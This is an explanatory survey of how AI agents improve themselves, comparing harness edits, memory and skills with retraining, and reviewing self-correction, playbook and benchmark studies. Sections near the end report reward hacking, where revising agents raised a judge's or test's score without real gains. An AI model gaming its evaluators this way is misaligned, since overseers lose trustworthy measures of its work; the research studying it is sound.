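# Self-improvement in AI agents: reusing outputs as feedback versus retraining

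## What can change when an agent improves

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model, a program that produces text, issues a command, receives the result and issues another until the task ends. Such an agent improves itself when it uses the records or products of its own work to do later work better. Developers can leave the model unchanged and let the agent carry notes, procedures and tools from one task to the next, or they can train the model further on what the agent produced. The idea of machines that improve machines dates from the 1960s, but most of the research on language-model agents is new. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers posted since 2024 and found that 74% dated from 2026, though part of its search favoured recent work.

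### The parts of an agent

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. They stay fixed during ordinary use. The *context* is the text the model receives when it acts, including its instructions, the task and the results of earlier commands. A model has no other memory, so given the same weights and context, it assigns the same probabilities to its possible next outputs.

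The *harness*, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software that turns the model into an agent. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026), a paper on automatic harness editing, lists the parts of a harness as prompts, control flow, tools, memory and context management. When the harness changes but the model's weights do not, the model is called a *frozen model*.

Suppose a company connects an agent to an unfamiliar sales database and asks how many customers renewed in March. The agent writes a query against a table called "subscriptions". The database returns an error because the table's real name is "subs_v2". The agent lists the tables, corrects the name and gets a number. The full record of this attempt, with every action, observation and outcome, is called a *trajectory*.

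The number may still be wrong. If the agent counted new customers along with renewals, the query would still run and return a plausible total. Catching that error requires a *verifier*, which is a test, rule or result from the environment that checks the output independently of the model's own assessment. The accounts department's figure for March would serve as one. The database's error message is also a verifier, but it only shows whether a query runs. Chen and colleagues use the word only for evaluators with guarantees of soundness, and they call a model that grades outputs without such guarantees a judge.

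### Weights and context

The agent's behaviour at any moment is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action:

π(a | c, θ), where c = H(x)

Here a is the action, θ the weights and c the context. The harness H builds c from x, which is the task plus whatever has happened in it so far. H includes everything the agent has stored.

If the agent gets the March question again a week later, the task x is the same. If θ and H are also the same, so are the context and the probability of every action. The agent may sample a better answer by chance, but last week's experience has made no difference. Experience can affect later answers only by changing θ or H. This is why researchers compare an improving agent with a *stateless baseline*, the same agent run with nothing carried over from earlier tasks.

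The agent might also have changed the database, for example by creating a summary table, which would make next week's question easier for any agent. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists the environment as a third thing that can change, beside the model and the harness. A researcher who wants to measure the agent alone can test it on an untouched copy of the database.

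*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the two routes as separate updates, one that replaces θ while the harness stays fixed and one that replaces the harness while θ stays fixed. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) gives a small example of the second. After a failed attempt, a separate "reflector" agent reads the trajectory, finds the cause and writes a short lesson L. The policy on a later, similar task becomes π(a | s, m, L, θ), where s is the current situation and m is stored memory. The lesson adds to the model's input without changing its weights.

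The two routes are a little less distinct inside the model. Ren and colleagues point out that a model reading its context builds up temporary internal values, which act much like short-lived changes to its weights. Those values disappear when the context does, so the argument about next week's question still holds. But they may help explain why a few lines of text can sometimes redirect a model so strongly.

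### Five changes to one database agent

The simplest change is the retry. After the error message enters the context, the agent uses the right table name in its second query and gives a better answer. The harness discards the context when the task ends, so next week the agent will try the wrong name, "subscriptions", again. Liu and colleagues hold that even saving the corrected answer does not count as lasting improvement of the agent unless the revision also changes something reusable in the model or the harness.

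An agent might keep a note that renewals are in the table "subs_v2", under status code 4. The harness saves this text and adds it to the context when a similar question arrives. The note can last indefinitely, but it helps only when the harness retrieves it and the model acts on it. If someone renames the table, the note becomes a source of errors, but anyone can read it and delete it.

The agent could instead save the working query as a *skill*, with a blank for the month. Next time, it fills in the blank and runs the query without having to work out the SQL from a description. Ren and colleagues define a skill by the reusable change it makes to the agent, which can be stored in a tool, an instruction, a memory entry or even the weights.

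Rewriting the query tool has a wider effect. If the agent edits the tool's code to always fetch the list of tables before running anything, every later task will use the new code, with no retrieval step that might fail. Any bug in that code will also affect every later task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) still classifies this edit as a change to the agent's "assets", because it revises an operation the agent can call. Changing the control code that decides when to query and when to stop would be a change of "architecture".

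Finally, engineers could collect the trajectories whose totals matched the accounts department's figures and train the model to make those actions more probable. This is *retraining*, and it changes θ. Afterwards the agent may go straight to "subs_v2" without a note in its context. The change applies wherever the weights are used, so it can also affect tasks unrelated to sales. Ren and colleagues describe retraining as slower and more expensive than editing the harness, but with more stable and more general effects. Engineers can restore an older copy of the weights, but they cannot delete a single mistaken lesson as they would a line in a file.

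| What the database agent does | Ren and colleagues' category | Liu and colleagues' category | What the next task inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries a failed query | Temporary execution state | Output | Nothing |
| Keeps a note on table names | Scaffold (memory) | Harness | Text, if the harness retrieves it |
| Saves the query as a skill | Depends on where the skill is stored | Harness | A procedure it can run |
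| Rewrites its query tool | Scaffold (tools) | Harness | The new tool, on every task |
| Trains on its successes | Foundation model | Foundation model | New weights, on every task |

Other surveys divide the field differently. Chen and colleagues sort first by what the system improves. They count 393 papers on its behaviour in deployment, 340 on its policy through a training phase, 318 on the evaluators that decide what counts as better and 139 on the work of AI research itself. Their deployment group includes some changes to weights, because test-time training adjusts a model's weights while it is in use. These adjustments may last only a session. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses nine dimensions, which also cover who makes a change, how often, and what test it must pass before the agent keeps it.

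The surveys disagree most about whether a retry counts as self-evolution. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) includes changes to an agent's "contextual state" if they are meant to improve future performance. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) requires that a change outlast the current session and that the agent itself decide when to change and what to modify. Retraining that engineers schedule and supervise would not qualify under this definition, however much it improved the model. The stricter definition suits a paper about security, which is concerned with changes nobody approved, but for measuring improvement, whether a change lasts matters more than who decided to make it.

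### Repeated and recursive improvement

An agent could make any of these changes a thousand times without improving *recursively*. Liu and colleagues separate the thing that changes from the *improver*, the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and applies the ones it selects. In simplified form:

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k), feedback]

X is the thing being improved, I is the improver and k is the round number. If the improver stays the same in every round, the process is repeated improvement. It is recursive self-improvement only if the improver also gets better.

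For the database agent, part of the improver might be an instruction to write one note after each failed query. The agent could follow it for a year and fill a large file without changing the instruction. Suppose it then finds that notes on what the columns mean have helped more than notes on table names, and rewrites the instruction to focus on column meanings. If its later notes are more useful as a result, the loop has become recursive. As part of its criterion, *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) requires that a later update use the modified component, as when a retrained evaluator's scores guide the next round of training, so a rewritten instruction that the agent never follows would not count.

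Being good at a task and being good at improving are separate abilities, as Liu and colleagues stress. A model that writes excellent queries may write poor notes about them. But the same model often does both jobs, and then training it can affect both. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) uses one model in this way. The model searches for good ways to divide work among copies of itself, trains on the resulting trajectories, and then runs the next search. After two cycles, a 27-billion-parameter model achieved 1.2 to 1.6 times its earlier performance per unit of output text on four benchmarks of open-ended tasks. That ratio can rise because answers get better or because they get shorter. It also measures task performance, so it is indirect evidence that the model became better at improving.

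In 1965, long before today's AI agents, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines". Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later used the term "seed AI" for a program that can modify its own architecture as well as learn new content. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also credits Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement". A seed AI works on itself, whereas Good's argument, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, concerns feedback in the development of technology, and it would apply equally to a laboratory where people and many AI systems together build the next system.

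Early designs for such programs differed in who or what judged the changes. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, much of its success depended on the user, who interpreted the outputs and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the change would raise its expected future reward. Today's agents rely on tests or a model's judgement instead of such proofs.

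In *Generalized Agent Iteration*, Yuan (2026) frames these issues as two questions about any improving system: whether the improving mechanism is part of the agent, and whether the standard that measures the agent is grounded outside it. In classical reinforcement learning, where a program alternates between evaluating its policy and improving it, the update rule and the basis for evaluation both lie outside the agent. Yuan distinguishes recursive self-improvement from this older kind by the improving mechanism being inside the agent. Yuan uses the second question to sort systems into "anchored", "goal drift" and "fully self-referential". The database agent is anchored as long as the accounts department's figures determine which queries it keeps. If it keeps whatever its own model rates highly, a query that miscounts can become a saved skill, and nothing outside the agent will correct it.

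The two questions also help clarify "recursive self-improvement", a term people now use loosely. Lee counts automatic edits to a harness around a frozen model as a form of it, and *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that this usage has spread among builders of software agents. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents in virtual and physical environments, reserves the term for changes to the improvement process itself and finds few systems that make them. Chen and colleagues set a stricter condition, since their "open-ended" version has no fixed external standard. An agent that rewrote its own improver but still had to match the accounts department's figures would be recursive by Yuan's definition but not open-ended by theirs. Nearly all the papers in Chen and colleagues' survey describe the bounded kind, in which a system improves against a standard it cannot alter.

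### Two accounts of where improvement comes from

On one account, an agent with a frozen model can improve quickly through practice, critique and stored skills. The database agent already knew how to write SQL but failed at first because it lacked a fact about table names, which one line of text supplied. If many failures are like this, a frozen model has considerable unused ability that a better harness can draw out without retraining. The harness can also add abilities the weights lack, as when an agent writes a program to do arithmetic that its model does unreliably.

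The other view is that lasting gains require changing the model's weights. Notes and skills can only guide what the model is already able to do, so a model that cannot plan a complicated query will not gain that ability from a note. Stored material also takes more work to use as it accumulates, because the harness must find the right item among thousands and the model must reread it on every task. Training removes the need for both steps and may produce habits that carry over to problems no note covers.

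A "lasting" gain can mean one that persists over time or one that carries over to new tasks. The note about "subs_v2" can survive for years and still be useless on any other company's database. The habit of listing the tables first would help on almost all of them, whether it is stored in a tool or in the weights. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from text-based games, defines a gain as self-improvement to the extent that it persists on instances, difficulty levels and tasks that the agent never met while improving, and as task fitting to the extent that it does not. A fair comparison of the two accounts under that definition needs *held-out tasks*, which the researchers keep out of the improvement process and use only to test its result.

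Improvement doesn't have to speed up under either account. A frozen agent could improve a lot in its first week with a new database and then level off, while a retrained one could improve a little with every round for years. Improvement would speed up only if each round made the next one more productive, which depends as much on the improver as on where the agent stores what it has learned.

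## Revising one piece of work through critique

An agent can use its own output during a task by criticising a draft and then revising it. This is the database agent's retry with a critique added, so it can improve only the current answer. An agent that stores lessons from its revisions, or a developer who trains a model on them, needs the revised answers to be better than the drafts, but often they are not.

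### Draft, critique, revise, stop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, describe the loop in its plainest form, with one frozen model in every role. The harness asks for a draft, returns the draft to the same model with a request for feedback, and then asks for a new version that takes the feedback into account. With M for the model, x for the task and y(t) for the draft after t rounds:

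fb(t) = M(x, y(t))

y(t+1) = M(x, y(0), fb(0), …, y(t), fb(t))

Each call also has its own instructions. The revision prompt contains every earlier draft and critique so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in these experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal that the work is finished.

In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 could replace it, and the next draft uses the formula. Feedback that includes a specific fault and remedy matters a great deal on some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote text to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

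Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, and the score for fitting up to 30 required concepts into a sentence rose from 15 to 45. The score on grade-school maths problems rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. The critique was at fault, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. The gain exceeded five points when an outside source identified which answers were wrong.

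*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applies the loop to whole attempts at a task. An "actor" makes an attempt, an "evaluator" scores the trajectory, and another model call uses the trajectory and score to write a short reflection on what went wrong. The harness adds the reflection to the actor's context, resets the environment and has the actor retry the same task. It keeps only the last one to three reflections, and in the experiments it did not carry them over to other tasks.

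The gains were much larger than Self-Refine's on maths. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials, while an agent that restarted without reflections stopped improving after six or seven. On 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the accuracy of a GPT-4 agent with a search tool rose from 39% to 51%. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, accuracy rose from 80% to 91%.

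These gains relied on signals from outside the model. ALFWorld reports when a task is complete. For HotpotQA, the harness compared each answer with the true one and let the agent retry only the questions it had got wrong, so it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. On HumanEval, the agent had no access to the official tests, but it wrote and ran up to six of its own, so its assessment of the code depended at least partly on how the code behaved.

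Shinn and colleagues measured the effects of tests and reflections on 50 hard Rust programming exercises. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with both tests and reflections. Tests alone left the score at 60%, while reflections alone lowered it to 52% because the agent could not tell when a program was already correct and went on to damage it. Self-written tests can also pass incorrect programs. On MBPP, another Python benchmark, about 16% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion scored 77.1% on MBPP, below plain GPT-4's 80.1%.

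### Fixing and breaking

A little arithmetic explains most of these results. Let p be the chance that the current answer is right, f the chance that a round of revision fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it breaks a right one. After the round, the chance of a right answer is

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

Suppose that p = 0.5, f = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The first round gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The next rounds give 0.66 and 0.696, and accuracy levels off at 0.75. It stops there because each round then breaks as many answers as it fixes. Setting pb equal to (1 − p)f gives the general ceiling:

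p* = f / (f + b)

The starting accuracy is not in this formula and determines only whether revision moves accuracy up or down towards the ceiling. If f equals b, the ceiling is 0.5, so an agent that starts at 0.5 never improves and one that starts higher gets worse. A round helps only if f/b is greater than p/(1 − p). To improve, a model that is right 95% of the time must fix wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it breaks right ones.

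Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same recurrence in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They measured the two rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy, which approached the calculated ceiling without passing it. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

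A perfect verifier sets b to 0, because the harness can keep every answer that passes. In the example above, accuracy would then rise to 0.65, 0.755 and 0.829 in the first three rounds and approach 1. Yang and colleagues saw accuracy converge to 100% when they supplied such a verifier. On harder tasks, f usually falls from round to round because the model fixes the easy errors first. Suppose half the answers are right, a quarter are wrong but have a 0.6 chance of repair in each round, and a quarter are wrong in ways the model can never repair. The average f is 0.3 in the first round, 0.17 in the second and 0.08 in the third. Even with a perfect verifier, accuracy cannot exceed 0.75.

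Program repair follows this pattern. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) models the effectiveness of successive repair attempts as an exponential decay and gives each model a half-life, the number of attempts after which effectiveness has halved. In *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025), a GPT-4 model gained almost nothing by its third attempt, while a much smaller Qwen model still made useful repairs on its fifth. The paper's explanation is that the stronger model fixes what it can early and leaves fewer tractable problems. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger one, perhaps because the errors strong models still make are deeper.

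### Revision without an outside check

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known negative result. It distinguishes *intrinsic self-correction*, in which the model gets no new information, from revision guided by the true answers. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 started at 95.5% accuracy. When the harness used the true answers to decide when to stop revising, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Without them, it fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, one round of review reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

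Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also criticized how researchers had measured the gains, arguing that some of Self-Refine's improvement came from a weak first prompt. When they put the full requirements for the required-concepts task into the first request, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after it. Their second objection was that revision uses extra model calls, which might improve results more if used another way. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of a model reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

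Newer models are better at correcting their own answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that a second pass raised accuracy on most tasks. They chose tasks where they thought revision might help, so their results do not directly overturn Huang and colleagues' findings.

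Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested a broader set of 29 open-weight models, many from 2024 and 2025. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but only 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

Both studies counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which is enough to calculate f and b for each case. In the table, SAT is a logic puzzle described below, BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. The ceiling is the level at which accuracy would settle if both rates stayed constant.

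| Model and task | Accuracy before and after one revision | f | b | Ceiling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0.74 | 0 | 100% | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 34% | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% → 13.5% | 0.12 | 0.77 | 14% | Stav and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open answers | 80.9% → 82.3% | 0.09 | 0.005 | 95% | Stav and colleagues |
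| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% → 43.0% | 0.35 | 0.19 | 65% | Zhang |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% → 92.2% | 0.27 | 0.025 | 91% | Zhang |

Accuracy can rise overall even when revision turns many right answers into wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more than three-quarters of its right answers but still gained overall because it had so few to begin with. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected more than a quarter of its errors and lost only 2.5% of its right answers, yet its accuracy fell slightly. Many of its reasoning traces also hit a length limit, which makes that result harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro rarely lost right answers, but it also corrected few errors. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning towards a first answer, which leaves fewer errors for a second pass to find.

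The wording of the request also matters. All five revision prompts that Zhang tried on BoolQ lowered average accuracy, and those that urged a change more strongly lowered it more. Zhang also trained a "gate", a small classifier that determines from the first answer whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. On a test of causal reasoning, though, a gate left a Qwen coding model at 56.1%, whereas revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%.

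So the blanket claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning no longer holds. The objection about compute still stands, because Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting. Developers have mostly moved on from having models critique their work without outside feedback. Chen and colleagues report that almost every new system in their survey bases its critique on an external source, such as running code, retrieving documents or calling a solver.

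### When checking is easier than producing

Revision without outside help works best on SAT, where the model must assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Finding a solution may require searching a huge number of combinations, but checking one only requires going through the formula one clause at a time, and a single false clause shows that the answer is wrong. None of the five models that Stav and colleagues tested changed more than about 6% of its right SAT answers to wrong ones. Across the subtasks of BBEH, they also found larger gains where answers were easier to verify, although other language models rated the verifiability.

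An agent can easily check its work only when it knows what to check. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Over five turns without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%. Gemini reached 75.8% when shown the checklist and 94.7% when told which items it had failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can make corrections but struggle to identify what needs correcting. However, the checklist also told the model what the graders wanted, so part of the improvement reflects a better description of the task.

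Models don't always correct their work, even when the feedback is good. When shown the checklist items it had failed, Llama-3.1-8B still met the full checklist on only 30% of problems. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models kept wrong answers despite critiques written with access to the correct answers.

Research questions often include requirements that the answer must meet. Suppose someone asks for a novel from the 1970s whose author trained as a chemist and whose first translation was into Finnish. Finding the book could take hundreds of searches, but checking a candidate takes about three. *AREX* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a research agent that uses this difference. An inner loop searches the web and produces an answer with supporting evidence and a confidence score from 0 to 100. An outer loop then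 checks the answer against one requirement at a time.

If the confidence is above a threshold, the agent returns the answer. If it is lower but some findings are useful, the agent keeps them and turns the unresolved constraints into the next research goal. If the search has gone badly wrong, the agent discards everything and starts again from the question. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the answer with the highest confidence.

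The larger version of AREX scored 82.5% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The Qwen model it was built from scored 63.8% before the Beijing team trained it on research trajectories and with reinforcement learning. When the team isolated the effect of the outer loop by accepting the trained agent's first answer, the score was 71.4%. The loop therefore accounts for 11.1 of the 18.7 points between AREX and the original model. The other 7.6 reflect the training, a tool that condenses the agent's research notes, and any differences in how the two models were tested. Without the condensing tool, the loop still added 10.2 points.

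Those figures measure what the loop adds to a model trained to use it. The team did not test the loop with the untrained Qwen model, where it might have helped less. Training did affect the full system, whose accuracy fell to 74.1% when the team replaced practice on decisive research steps with practice on random ones. The loop also gives the agent more time to search, and the team did not compare it with a vote among several independent runs.

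AREX's audit uses evidence from the web, but the model still decides whether that evidence is good enough. Nearly 96% of its correct answers had a confidence of at least 90, so the agent rarely discarded them. However, about 45% of its wrong answers had a confidence of 60 or more. The paper calls the process recursive self-improvement, but the outer loop improves an answer without changing the agent.

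### When the critic's score stops tracking quality

An essay can't be formally verified, so an agent revising one relies on a critic's opinion instead. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested what happens when an agent keeps revising to satisfy such a critic. They began with 23 college application essays by human writers. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay against a rubric and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote the essay. After five rounds, they compared GPT-3.5's scores with those of human annotators who had used the same rubric.

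The judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. As the rounds went on, the judge rated the revised essays much higher than people did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. This is *reward hacking*, in which the measured score rises without the quality it is supposed to measure. The term usually refers to training, but here the weights were frozen. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising.

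When Pan and colleagues showed another copy of GPT-3.5 each essay with no record of earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. So poor grading alone doesn't explain the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores. The gap was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same amount of past conversation, and it grew when they shared more of it. It was not statistically significant when they saw different amounts. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. That suggests giving the critic a fresh context, though the evidence comes from a small set of essays and an old model. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem, and human scores for its essays were rising again by the later rounds.

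Feedback from running code can fail in a similar way. An appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), by researchers at the company Weco AI, describes agents that repeatedly rewrote programs to improve a measured score. The score improved with no gain on the real task in 73.8% of runs on KernelBench, which involves code for graphics processors, and 46.8% of runs on ALE-Bench, which involves algorithm design. The measurements came from outside the model but covered only part of what the programs had to do.

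## Carrying notes and past attempts to new tasks

Reflexion's lessons helped only with retries of the same task. An agent with a lasting memory can also use its lessons on later tasks. How much they help depends on what the harness stores, how it finds the right item and whether that item was correct.

### What goes into a memory

The designer of an agent's memory has to decide which attempts to store. Successful attempts give the agent examples to copy. Failed attempts are also informative, but an attempt may involve forty actions, and the outcome alone doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

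An agent can store the raw trajectory, with every query and result, or a lesson that the model writes after reading the trajectory. A raw trajectory keeps details that a lesson might omit, but it can be thousands of *tokens* (the word fragments that models process) long. Some systems collect their lessons in a *playbook*, a long, itemised list of strategies, facts and warnings.

The harness can include all of a small memory in every context, but it has to search a larger one. It usually does this by converting each item into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then retrieves the few items closest to the current task. The closest item isn't always useful, because it may be out of date.

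Every model's context also has a length limit. When a memory no longer fits, the harness can delete old items, merge duplicates or have the model write a shorter version. Each of these can remove details that a later task needs.

### Replaying successful attempts

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) store whole trajectories and show parts of them to the model as examples. Their agent plans the task, then alternates between reasoning and acting. Before each action, the harness compares the agent's goal, plan and latest reasoning with the stored trajectories and adds the closest passages to the context. An agent searching for a lamp sees how earlier attempts found lamps, and gets different examples once it needs to switch the lamp on.

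The memory starts with 4 to 18 human-written examples. The agent then practises on training tasks, and the harness keeps only the successful attempts. With GPT-4o-mini as the frozen model, success on held-out ALFWorld tasks rose from 73% to 89%. It rose from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database, and from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, a game of combining elements. The ALFWorld result slightly exceeded the 88% that the larger GPT-4o achieved with only the human examples. The original agent could do about as well with two or three tries at each test task, but only if something outside the agent identified the successful one.

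On ALFWorld, the first 100 training tasks raised success by 11 points, and the next 3,400 added only 5. Sarukkai and colleagues explain that the harness retrieves each new example less often as the collection grows, so each one influences fewer decisions.

Results also varied between runs that used the same training tasks. An early success becomes an example for later attempts, which then tend to follow the same approach, good or bad. The researchers therefore grew five collections in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best. They also scored each trajectory τ by what happened when the agent used it:

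Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is the number of times the harness retrieved τ during that task. A trajectory retrieved five times in a successful task and three times in a failed one scores 5/8. Some successful trajectories scored badly because they contained poor decisions that happened not to affect the original outcome. A good trajectory can also score badly if the harness retrieves it mainly for difficult tasks.

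The final collection kept only the highest-scoring trajectory for each training task. Using both kinds of selection raised success to 93% on ALFWorld and 82% on InterCode-SQL. On Wordcraft, success was highest, at 72%, with trajectory scoring alone. Maintaining five collections required five times as many model calls during practice but none extra at test time.

### A playbook that grows by small edits

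Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, store written lessons instead. They built their system, ACE, in response to a failure they call *context collapse*. In an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model rewrites all its notes after each task. They ran this method on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 tasks, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model shortened the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

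ACE edits its playbook item by item instead of rewriting the whole thing. A generator attempts the task and marks which playbook items were helpful or misleading. A reflector extracts lessons from the trajectory, and a curator turns them into a few new or revised items. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful. Ordinary code, not a model, then merges the edits, so an edit to one item can't erase the others. The harness uses embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates, either after every edit or only when the playbook no longer fits in the context window.

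All three roles used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so the lessons didn't come from a stronger model. On AppWorld, the agent's average score was 42.4% without a playbook. Building a playbook on training tasks raised the score on separate test tasks to 59.4% when the reflector was given the correct solutions, and to 57.2% when it was given only the results of running the agent's code. When the agent instead updated its playbook after each test task, it scored 56.1%, or 59.5% if it started with a playbook from training.

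The reflector needs a signal of this kind. In FiNER, a benchmark in which the model assigns one of 139 labels to items in financial documents, a wrong label produces no error message. Learning during the test raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when the reflector saw the right answers, but lowered it to 67.3% without them. On Formula, a set of financial calculations, ACE gained 11 points even without the answers. Zhang and colleagues note that without reliable feedback, misleading signals can pollute a playbook.

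Providers can reuse the processing of text that stays the same between calls, which lowers the cost of using a long playbook. In a test with GPT-5.1, this reuse covered 91.8% of the input tokens and cut the input bill by 82.6%.

### Testing agents with and without their history

A high score late in a series of tasks may only mean that the later tasks were easier. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each system twice on the same tasks, once with its experience from earlier tasks and once without it. The benchmark, from UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Snorkel AI, has 301 tasks in six domains, and two or three experts reviewed each domain. The tasks in each domain share a hidden structure that a model could not have learned in training.

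| Domain | Tasks | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | 19 issues in two code repositories | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Querying a database | 40 questions | What obscure column names and formats mean |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 datasets on a fictional disease | Which factors matter across five studies |
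| Playing poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates by product and city |

The domains use different scoring scales, so the researchers express improvement as a share of the room each system had to improve:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1.0 without its history and 0.55 with it has a normalised gain of 25%, because it gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60. In the database domain, a correct answer earns more points when the agent uses fewer exploratory queries. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 8.2 out of 40 without its history and 22.05 with it, a normalised gain of 43.6%.

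The simplest method, keeping the full history of earlier tasks in the model's context, had the highest average gain, at 25.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. ACE gained 8.6% and was the most expensive system, at $62.80 per run. The two ran on different models, but the difference was also large when both used GPT-5.4. In the table, a "notepad" is a set of notes that the model rewrites as it works. Mem0 is a memory system that extracts facts at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. The last column comes from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which has slightly different figures.

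| System | Model | Gain in the paper | Cost per run | Gain on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 | 24.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 | 24.1% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 | 18.2% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 | 22.4% |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 | 18.9% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 | 12.0% |
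| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 | 7.7% |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 | 15.6% |

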